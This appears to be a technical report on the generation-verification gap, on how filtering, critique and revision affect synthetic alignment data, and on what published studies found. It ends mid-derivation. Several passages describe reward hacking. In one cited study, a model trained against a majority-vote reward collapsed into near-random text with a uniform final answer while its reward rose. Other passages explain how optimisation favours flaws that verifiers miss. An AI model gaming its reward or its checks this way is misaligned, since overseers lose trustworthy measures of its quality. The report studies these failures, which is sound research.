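# Critique, revision and the generation-verification gap in synthetic alignment data

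## What is the generation-verification gap?

Synthetic alignment data is text that language models write, score or rewrite, and that developers use to train language models to behave well. It replaces some of the examples and ratings that people would otherwise supply, and it is cheap. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) estimates that comparing two responses costs a dollar or more when a person does it and less than a cent when a strong model does. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, routinely uses such data. When it announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training conversations, responses and rankings of responses.

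A model may recognise a good response more reliably than it can write one at the first attempt. This is the usual explanation for how a model that writes poor responses can still provide useful training data. If it is right, selecting from the model's responses gives better training examples than using them all. The generation-verification gap is the rise in average quality when a verifier (a model or program that scores, accepts or rejects responses) selects among the responses of a generator (the model that wrote them).

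### One prompt through a pipeline

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a data set in which users ask an assistant for advice on ethically awkward decisions. In one prompt, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid complains that attackers now move faster than the grid's analysts. Staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of network capacity, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks what the threshold should be. A model invented this scenario and wrote the prompt, and a model then rewrote the prompt to sound more like a real user.

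Next the generator drafts a response. Suppose the draft recommends 25% and adds a few safeguards. A judge, a language model prompted to act as a verifier, reads the prompt and the draft and gives a score of, say, 4 out of 10. A critique describes what is wrong with the draft, in this case that it gives a figure without information about the grid's spare capacity and ignores the cause of the earlier outage. A revision is a new version of the existing response, written with or without a critique. In the finished response that Kutasov and colleagues print, the assistant declines to name a number, asks why the earlier automation failed, and proposes tiers, with automatic action for easily reversed measures and human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt supply. A verifier may then check the revision too. Filtering means keeping the responses the verifier accepts and discarding the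 rest, without changing any of them.

Real pipelines skip or merge stages. For this data set, a fresh instance of Claude reviewed each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response in the same pass. A constitution is a written statement of principles for producing or judging training data. The practice comes from Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method. When one model drafts, criticises and revises its own response, researchers call it self-refinement. Other developers use a separate critique model trained specifically to criticise responses.

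The simplest way to train on the finished text is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The judge's verdicts can also supply preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt with a record of which is better. Developers use this data to train a preference model to predict which response people or an AI judge would prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained keeps writing new responses, a preference model or some other verifier scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model can also learn to raise its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, which is known as reward hacking.

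Best-of-N is a simpler procedure that covers much of this report's subject. It involves drawing N responses to one prompt and keeping the one that the verifier ranks highest. In rejection sampling, a developer does this for many prompts and then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses. Lambert says successful implementations use 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt.

### The definition

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the intuition about sorting into a quantity. Let f be the generator and u(x, y) the true quality of response y to prompt x. J(f) is the average of u over the prompts and f's responses to them. In mathematics, u can be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The power-grid prompt has no answer key, so J(f) and every measurement of the gap there depend on whose idea of good advice is used to define u.

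The verifier g has no access to u. It supplies its own score, u_g(x, y), and a weight function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. The reweighted distribution, written f[w(u_g)], gives each response a probability proportional to f(y|x) × w(u_g(x, y)): how often the generator writes it, times how much weight the verifier's score earns it. The gap is the difference in average quality between the two distributions:

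gap(f, g) = J(f[w(u_g)]) − J(f)

For filtering, w is 1 when the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model also fits this scheme, with w = exp(score/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty and a weaker preference for high scores. When the same model is both generator and verifier, the gap measures how much it could improve by using its own judgement.

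In the conference version of the paper, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with an arithmetic problem: a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The generator answers five times and gets the right answer, $10, three times, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier misjudges two of the five answers, rejecting a right one and accepting a wrong one that gives the babysitter an unexplained $2 bonus. Two of the three answers it accepts are right, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

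Absolute gaps are hard to compare across generators. A generator that is already 99% accurate can have a gap of at most one percentage point, and its few errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap. For each prompt, they divide the rise in quality by the distance between the generator's average quality and the best possible quality, then average these fractions over the prompts.

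### A worked example

Suppose 40% of a generator's drafts for some prompt are good, and the verifier passes 80% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 drafts, it passes 32 good ones and 12 bad ones, so about 73% of the 44 kept drafts are good. The gap is the rise from 40% to 73%, or about 33 points. A perfect verifier would raise the share of good drafts by 60 points, so the relative gap is about 0.55.

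If the verifier also passes 80% of the bad drafts, it keeps 32 good drafts and 48 bad ones, so 40% of the kept drafts are good, the same share as the generator produced. The gap is zero, although the verifier still accepts four in five good drafts, because the filtering amounts to discarding a fifth of the data at random.

The general case takes one line. Write p for the share of drafts that are good, t for the share of good drafts that pass and b for the share of bad drafts that pass. Then

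gap = p(1 − p)(t − b) / (pt + (1 − p)b)

If b is larger than t, the gap is negative and filtering makes the data worse. The formula also shows how much the same verifier's worth varies with the generator. With t at 80% and b at 20% throughout:

| Good drafts | Drafts kept | Good among those kept | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 21 points | 0.23 |
| 40% | 44% | 73% | 33 points | 0.55 |
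| 90% | 74% | 97% | 7 points | 0.73 |

On a hard prompt where only 10% of drafts are good, more than two thirds of the drafts that pass the filter are still bad. A developer who trains on them is mostly teaching the model mistakes, even when the generation-verification gap is clearly positive.

The verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is 80% in every row, so accuracy is a poor guide to what filtering will achieve. A verifier that passes everything is 90% accurate on drafts that are 90% good but contributes nothing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and instead use "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. For a single prompt with right and wrong answers, this is the gap under filtering. They also tested whether verifier gain predicts actual improvement. For each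 of 144 generator-verifier pairs, they resampled answers until the verifier accepted one, up to a limit of three or ten attempts. The gain calculated from a single round of verdicts tracked the actual improvement, and did so considerably better with a limit of ten than with three.

Song and colleagues' definition reweights responses within each prompt and leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. A developer who applies one threshold to the responses from all prompts also changes the mix, because more responses to easy prompts pass. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four responses each, taking the best response per prompt keeps all five prompts, while taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. In alignment data, the prompts that drop out are likely to be the ones on which the model behaves worst.

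### When selection makes a better model

A positive gap means that the selected text is better on average than the drafts. Song and colleagues set three conditions for training on that text to produce a better model: the drafts must vary in quality, the verifier must be informative, and training must reproduce the selected distribution.

The first two follow from the formula above. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the drafts are all good or all bad, as when a generator always picks the most likely next word and so writes the same response every time. The factor t − b is zero when the verifier passes good and bad drafts at the same rate. When quality comes in degrees, the corresponding requirement is that the weights correlate positively with true quality among the generator's responses to every prompt. This guarantees a positive gap, and even a crude and often mistaken verifier can meet it.

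The third condition is that the trained model's average quality lies within ε of the selected distribution's. The model then improves by at least the gap minus ε. If the gap is 33 points and ε is 5, the improvement is at least 28 points. Song and colleagues report that the quality lost in fine-tuning is often small. They are more concerned that the trained model may score higher than the data it learned from because fine-tuning taught it the answer format that a benchmark expects. Comparing scores before and after training would count that as self-improvement. Measuring the gap on the selected responses, before any training, avoids the problem.

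A verifier can also become uninformative during training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on mathematics without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and solutions were rewarded if they reached the most common final answer. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did under training with the true answers. On a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer for almost every question. Once all the solutions agree, a majority vote accepts all of them, and t equals b.

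### Other uses of the term

The term "generation-verification gap" has other meanings in the literature, one of them close to the opposite. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the chance that at least one of K responses is correct minus the chance that the verifier picks a correct one. If the generator with 40% good drafts produces ten, at least one is good 99.4% of the time. A verifier that picks at random succeeds 40% of the time, so the gap is 59 points by this definition and zero by Song and colleagues'. With a perfect verifier, the gap is zero by this definition and about 59 points by theirs. A better verifier therefore shrinks the gap that Saad-Falcon and colleagues measure but widens the one that Song and colleagues measure.

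In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) treat the gap as a property of a problem where a simple verifier is easier to learn from the data than a good generator. They present this as the best-supported explanation of why reinforcement learning against a learned verifier often beats direct training on the same preference data. From here on, this report uses the term as Song and colleagues define it.

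### Judging, criticising and repairing

All these definitions rest on the idea that verification is easier than generation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that writing a response requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not. Any verifier can serve as a generator by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between the two tasks is how much work the search takes. The search is harder in creative work because the result has to be new as well as good.

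This argument is sound as far as effort is concerned, but it depends on the verifier's verdicts being right. That is in doubt for a prompt like the power-grid one, where no easy and certain check exists. The asymmetry also does not hold everywhere. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, cites work on other tasks in which models generate better than they verify.

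The slogan also combines three separate abilities. A model may be able to tell a good response from a bad one, to say what is wrong with the bad one, or to write a better one. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions for step-by-step reasoning: detecting that an error exists, finding the step where it occurs, and producing an alternative. It cites a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues in which models could not find their own errors but could correct them once told where they were. Samanta and colleagues are unimpressed that the models could make these corrections, which is reasonable because a model that restarts from the last correct step needs only the skill it used to write the original solution.

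Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, compared how often models recognised their own errors with how often they corrected them, using 500 school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its own wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 29% when told to check its work and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% and corrected 27%. When Li gave each of these two models its own guess about where the error was, which is a crude form of critique, the correction rates fell to 13% and 15%. These models are old and the problems are easy. Li also tested them only on wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% for detection, and the results don't show how often the models would change a right answer to a wrong one. The results do show that a model's detection rate doesn't predict its correction rate.

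The formal gap covers only the first ability. Reweighting changes how often each of the generator's responses appears but adds no new ones. If all hundred drafts to the power-grid architect recommend a number, even the best verifier can only choose the least bad number. A revision can produce a response outside that set, which may be better or worse. So rewriting could still help when the gap is zero, and a large gap is no evidence that the same model can write a useful critique or act on one.

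## Is judging a response easier than writing one?

The usual argument that judging a response is easier than writing one comes from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Sudoku on grids of any size belongs to NP. Checking a completed grid takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes, while every known method of completing one can take exponentially many steps as the grid grows. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are much easier to check than to find, but nobody has proved it.

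A proof would still leave the question open for language models. The theory concerns the hardest instances of a problem, the best possible algorithm, and how fast the work grows as instances get larger. A trained model is a single procedure of fixed size, learned from text, that answers prompts of ordinary length. It can fail at a check that a few lines of code would perform instantly, and it can write a good answer with hardly any search because its training text contained thousands of similar ones.

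### Is checking easier in general?

Mathematicians define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the theory supports only the claim that where checking is easy, it is probably easier than solving. For other problems, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

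But a verifier need not handle every program. It can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear, or require a proof along with the program. Filtering works the same way, since a developer can discard doubtful responses. Suppose 40% of a generator's drafts are good, and a strict verifier passes 20% of the good drafts and 1% of the bad ones. About 93% of the drafts that pass are good, but the generator has to write nearly twelve drafts for each one kept.

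This works only if bad responses look doubtful. A dishonest author, or a reinforcement learning run that rewards high scores, favors responses the verifier will accept, so the bad ones that get through look clearly fine. Optimists about verification answer that somebody else can point out the flaw, and that a specific accusation is easy to check. For example, finding a security hole in a large program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once an expert has shown where it is.

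That is a good argument for critiques, but it gives less support to a verdict that a response has no serious fault, which is what a developer ultimately wants, because a critic who finds nothing may have missed something. People also rarely notice errors that are very hard to detect, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such errors are rare. Developers need to measure whether a particular model judges better than it writes on each task.

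### Mathematics, sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so that differences in instruction training would not affect the comparison. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 responses and then judged each one.

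The study compared three ways of judging. In the multiple-choice method, the model labels a response "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability it gives to "Correct" is the score. In the chain-of-thought method, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a mark out of ten or a yes-or-no verdict. In the tournament method, the model compares responses two at a time, and the winners go on to the next round.

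On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models rarely gained anything from judging their own work. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a gap of zero or below under nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. In a later test of combined verifiers, however, Song and colleagues list a gap of 3.4 points for Qwen-2 0.5B, using multiple choice at its best threshold. Chain-of-thought judging always produced a positive gap for medium and large models, but multiple choice sometimes failed to, even for Qwen-1.5 32B.

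The paper's best-known finding is that the relative gap grows with the compute used in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The rise was steady with chain-of-thought scores, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

The growth of the relative gap with model size is weaker evidence of improving judgement than it seems. The relative gap rises with the share of good drafts even when the verifier stays the same. In the worked example earlier, it rose from 0.23 to 0.73 as the share of good drafts went from 10% to 90%. Larger models write more good drafts, so some of the growth would occur even if they judged no better.

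Better evidence comes from letting one model judge another's responses. Song and colleagues found that, for a fixed generator, the gap grew with the size of the verifier. It shrank as the generator got stronger when the verifier was fixed, presumably because a strong model's remaining errors are harder to spot. A small model checking a larger one did not reliably produce a positive gap.

Lu and colleagues, whose study included models with further training in reasoning, were more pessimistic about self-checking. Models gained little from verifying their own answers on any task. Stronger models were worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families. This is probably because models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, a bias that training in reasoning can strengthen. Their findings are compatible with Song and colleagues' results, in which the absolute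 gap didn't grow with compute either. The small gains from self-checking are a concern for pipelines in which a model reviews its own drafts.

The task matters as much as the model. Song and colleagues also tried trivia questions and 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles. These are their results for three Qwen-2 models, with gaps in percentage points:

| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
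|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Sudoku is a standard example of a task where answers are easy to check, but only the largest models benefited from checking. The 72B model's accuracy almost tripled. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training text included people checking mathematics but not sudoku, though they admit that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation fits the general point that an easy check helps only a model that has learned to carry it out.

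### Repeated rounds

The generation-verification gap can shrink quickly when a developer repeats selection and training to improve a model further. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics, using yes-or-no verdicts with written reasoning. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and no more slowly in larger models than in smaller ones. With multiple-choice judging, which they tried on the 7B model, the gap nearly vanished after one round.

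The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues tracked the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. From round to round, this chance rose for small k, as expected, but fell for large k, so the trained model never solved some problems that the original model had occasionally solved. This is probably because the verifier rejected correct answers when they were rare, and training then removed them.

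Combining judging methods helps a little within a round. Each method alone gave Qwen-2 72B a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only the responses that passed all three raised it to 3.7. The methods often disagreed about the same response, so each caught errors that the others missed.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Song and colleagues expected the trivia result because they reasoned that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, and asking it to check its answer adds no knowledge. However, *The Future of Facts* reports a clear generation-verification gap on factual questions.

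The researchers invented 150 facts so that no model could have seen them before. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them after every pass through the data. They tested generation by asking, for example, what cures the disease, and verification by asking the model to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

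The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. At first they could do neither, then with more exposure they could recognise the right answer but not recall it, and with still more exposure most of them could do both. A true-or-false decision is easier than producing an exact name, much as people recognise a face before they can name it. Further training on unrelated facts brought the gap back, because recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

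Commercial models showed the same stages on real data. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score instead, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Stock index prices, which many more websites record, reached the final stage for earlier years than the basketball scores did, and lottery numbers never reached it.

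*The Future of Facts* suggests that Song and colleagues got a null result because their models had seen the trivia often enough to be in the final stage. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the 72B model got most of the questions wrong. A trivia set probably contains a mix of familiar and unknown facts, with few in the narrow stage between.

The two studies also measured different things. In *The Future of Facts*, the researchers supplied the wrong answers. In Song and colleagues' test, the model had to reject its own wrong answers, which are the ones it finds most plausible. If a model always gives the right score for half the games and the wrong score for the rest, its accuracy is 50%, but its answers to any one prompt are all right or all wrong, so selecting among them can't help. A model can therefore be good at recognizing right answers without having a gap that a developer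 can use.

### Stories and health advice

*Rubric Curriculum RL* measures the gap in short fiction, where quality is a matter of opinion. This is closer to most alignment data than sudoku or trivia is. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote N stories for a prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories and chose the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the chosen story to a single draft more than half the time even at N = 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8B model at every N.

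For N = 2 the paper splits the gap into two factors:

gap = (average difference in quality between two drafts) × (judge's skill)

The judge's skill is its probability of choosing the better draft minus one half, with more weight on pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time whatever the difference, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. As in the formula for filtering, the gap is zero if either factor is zero, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse draft. The researchers also prove that a small enough training step that rewards the winning drafts raises average quality in proportion to the gap.

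Larger steps are riskier. The researchers first trained the 4B model on marks from a judge that used a fixed rubric (a list of criteria). The marks kept rising, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off at around 55–65% within a few hundred steps, and strings of stray symbols appeared in some stories. When they trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, the model kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

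Their remedy was to change the rubric before the decline set in. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion counts for half the reward and the older ones share the other half. The model writes eight stories per prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the fraction of the other seven it beats.

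In theory, judging one criterion at a time gives more information about each criterion than an overall verdict does. Under a standard model of noisy comparisons, an overall verdict on K equally important criteria gives about 1/K² as much information about any one of them as comparing responses on that criterion alone. For 13 criteria, that is less than 1%.

With the changing rubric, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps and reached a win rate of about 74% with GPT-5.2 as judge. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which, and they preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. They agreed with one another only moderately, as people usually do about fiction. The human result matters because the other tests rely on language models, which might be biased toward the kind of stories the trained model writes.

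The changing rubric does not account for all of this. Pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached a win rate of 69.6%, while a changing rubric with absolute marks reached only 55.7%. The order of the criteria hardly mattered, since three random orders did as well as the planned one or better. The method needs no human ratings, but people wrote the rubric, so the model was not relying only on its own idea of a good story.

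The results were different on health questions, where absolute marks with a changing rubric did nearly as well as the full method. They raised the 4B model's score by 13.4%, compared with 14.6% for the full method. The researchers attribute this to the health criteria being easier to check. A judge can decide fairly definitely whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, so an absolute mark is meaningful, whereas the clarity of a story's plot is easier to judge by comparing it with another story's.

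### Models that write better than they judge

People can usually understand more than they can produce. West, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that the reverse seems to be true of generative models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 10 of 13 language data sets, at least one of the two models wrote better answers than people did but was worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 also made frequent errors on multiple-choice questions about passages it had written.

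When GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of an article, it was right every time if the wrong summaries were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time if they were wrong in subtle ways.

West and colleagues compared models with people, but a model that writes better and judges worse than a person can still judge well enough to improve its own drafts. Their results show that fluent writing is poor evidence of good judgement, but not that the gap is negative, because they did not ask the models to select among their own responses.

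Later models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested nine reasoning models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on mathematics solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. They created the flaws by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a premise from the question, or having a model write a circular argument. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems and graded well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. When only the reasoning was wrong, OpenAI's o1 noticed the flaw 25% of the time, GPT 5 noticed it 52% of the time, and Claude Fable 5, the best model, noticed it 83% of the time.

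Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people on the easier problems. The participants solved 81% of them and graded the flawed solutions correctly 75% of the time, a much smaller drop than in most of the models.

The models often solved the problem themselves, compared the final answers, and passed the solution when they matched. To test whether the right answer was causing the lenient verdicts, Sun and colleagues took solutions that had fooled four open models and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the flawed reasoning unchanged. Between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed from pass to fail.

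Some of the supposed errors are debatable. Deleting a step leaves a gap that a sympathetic reader can fill, and the human graders were close to chance on those cases too. In one printed example, the solution gives the answer as 20 trucks because 20 and its double make 60, and adds some invented principles. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks. The solution never derives the answer, but it contains a valid check of it.

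The study also shows that the gap depends heavily on the definition of quality. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares answers is excellent at assessing whether a solution's final answer is right, but it can be nearly useless at assessing whether the reasoning is sound.

### What carries over to alignment data

None of these experiments defines quality as how well a response follows a set of values, so conclusions about alignment data drawn from them are extrapolations. The most useful distinction is between faults visible in the text and those that take further knowledge to detect.

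A judge with the right criterion can find some faults just by reading the response, such as a slur, a missing warning, or a threshold given to the power-grid architect without asking about the earlier outage. The health results suggest that models can use such criteria well, and a model may well make these mistakes in a first draft and notice them afterwards.

False claims are harder to catch. If the generator wrote one because it didn't know the truth, the same model will usually accept it when judging, unless it can recognise the fact but not recall it. Subtle manipulation is harder still, because it works by seeming reasonable and there is no answer to compare it with. If a model can't tell manipulation from honest persuasion while writing, there is no obvious reason to expect it to do better while judging. A judge that looks mainly for the right recommendation may also pass a response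 that reaches it for bad reasons, as the mathematics graders did. That would be a problem for data meant to teach a model why to behave well.

Filtering can make hidden faults more common. Suppose 40 out of 100 drafts are good, 30 contain a visible fault and 30 contain a hidden one. A judge that catches every visible fault and no hidden one keeps 70 drafts. The share of good drafts rises from 40% to 57%, but the share with a hidden fault also rises, from 30% to 43%. A second pass with the same judge changes nothing, because it accepts everything that is left. A developer who measures quality with a similar judge would see the share of acceptable drafts rise from 70% to 100%.

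*The Future of Facts* found that models trained on a new answer to an old question stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. If changes in values work the same way, a judge trained on a revised policy may keep approving responses that follow the previous version.

A judge from another model family should help where its blind spots differ from the generator's. Lu and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they come from tasks with known answers. Models trained on similar text may also share errors. In *The Future of Facts*, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about stock index prices correctly, yet they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

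## Can a model improve a response by criticising it?

Unlike selection, revision can produce a response better than any of the drafts, but it can also make a good draft worse. Early studies had conflicting results on which effect is larger when a model revises using its own critiques.

### Noticing a flaw and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, and to criticise and rewrite such summaries. In one example, a summary of a story about "king Steve" gives the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revision adds that the kingdom is in Minecraft. Each model learned all the tasks together from human demonstrations, so it had the same knowledge available for writing, judging and criticising.

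To compare these abilities on one scale, the researchers measured how well the model could use each one to pick the better of two summaries. For discrimination, the model kept the summary it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model criticised both summaries, and people judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were. The summary with the less serious flaw was selected. The baseline was a single summary with no selection. The gain from discrimination over this baseline is therefore a generation-verification gap, measured using best-of-2 selection with the model verifying its own summaries.

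Both methods generally beat the baseline, but choosing summaries by the models' ratings gave better results than choosing them by the models' critiques. The difference was about the same at every model size. If anything, the critiques had an advantage in this comparison, because people threw out the invalid ones. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not put into words.

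However, a model can rate a response accurately without finding a flaw in it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often have problems, and mark down a summary without finding anything wrong with it. The results also varied by task, with ratings beating critiques on a logic puzzle but doing worse on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. If a model can give a low score but can't identify the flaw, a developer can still use the score to filter responses, but a reviser can't learn from it what to change.

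The critiques did help people. When a labeller had deliberately hidden a flaw in a summary, other labellers found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

Saunders and colleagues then had the models rewrite their own summaries, with or without a critique. Small models gained almost nothing either way, and when they had to rewrite every summary, the versions based on critiques were especially bad. Large models gained from both. Critiques seemed to give them an extra advantage only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. This comparison is not quite fair, because a model can also make several attempts without a critique. When the model wrote eight revisions without critiques and kept the best, it did about as well as with critiques, possibly better. The results were noisy, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from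 trying again and choosing a good attempt.

### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could revise its work without special training. The method uses one model and three prompts. The first prompt produces a draft. The second asks for a critique that names a specific problem and suggests a change. The third asks for a revision, with all earlier drafts and critiques included. The last two steps repeat until the critique indicates that nothing needs changing, up to a maximum of four rounds.

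In one example, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The critique describes the loop as slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, and the revision uses it.

These were the results for GPT-4, then one of the strongest models:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
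| Inventing acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using 20–30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Unlike some of the other figures, the dialogue scores are the percentage of comparisons that each version won, so each pair adds up to 100. GPT-4 judged the refined reply better about three times in four. This is a large effect, but it does not mean that quality tripled. Madaan and colleagues report a 71% correlation between GPT-4's judgments and human preferences.

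Critiques also helped more on some tasks than on others. ChatGPT scored 43.2 on sentiment reversal with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and zero with none. On making code faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same conditions, so specific critiques added less than three points over repeated rewriting without critiques.

Performance on mathematics barely improved because the critiques missed most of the errors. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its solutions, although only about 75% of them were right. It therefore missed at least three quarters of the wrong solutions, even if every solution it criticised was wrong. When the model had outside feedback on whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

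Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from mathematics and code in which refinement had failed. In 33% the critique put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it suggested an unsuitable repair, and in 6% the model carried out good advice badly. They blame the critique for the first two groups and conclude that poor feedback causes nearly all failures. But an unsuitable repair is a failure to fix the error, even if it first appears in the critique. If those cases are counted as failures to fix, about two thirds of the failures were in fixing errors rather than locating them. The sample is small, and the breakdown has no category for errors that the critique missed altogether.

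### Hints and weak first prompts

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that earlier successes on reasoning tasks depended on help a model would not normally have. Some experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its first answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice test, this would raise the score even of a model that just guessed among the remaining options.

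When the correct answers were used to decide whether GPT-3.5 should revise, its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school mathematics and from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. Without them, its accuracy after two rounds of revision fell to 74.7% on mathematics and 41.8% on common-sense questions. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on mathematics, and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues tried several critique prompts with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and all of them lowered accuracy. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, but it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

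Huang and colleagues also objected to weak first prompts. In the Self-Refine experiment with required words, the critique prompt explained the task more clearly than the drafting prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the drafting prompt, ChatGPT's first drafts scored 81.8, compared with 67.0 for Madaan and colleagues' refined versions. Refining the new drafts lowered their score to 75.1.

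Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found both problems in prominent studies. They argued that a fair test of self-correction gives the drafting step everything that the revising step will have. They found that some of Self-Refine's drafting prompts contained examples with the wrong labels. They raised a similar objection to Constitutional AI, where the first prompt did not ask for a harmless response but the later ones did.

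Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where answers were unusually easy to check. If a model lists politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Revision also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after extensive training in writing critiques. They concluded that models could generally use good feedback but could not produce it.

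The objection to weak prompts matters less to a developer who only wants better data and doesn't need to know whether the improvement came from a critique or from clearer instructions. But it suggests first trying to put the criteria in the drafting prompt, which takes less compute than critique and revision.

### When revision breaks even

These conflicting results make more sense once the quality of the drafts is taken into account. Let p be the share of drafts that are good, a the share of bad drafts that revision repairs, and b the share of good drafts that it spoils. (In the filtering formula, b was the pass rate for bad drafts.) The good responses after revision are the good drafts that survive plus the bad drafts that revision repairs:

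new share of good responses = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Subtracting p gives a change of a − p(a + b), so revision helps only when

p < a / (a + b)

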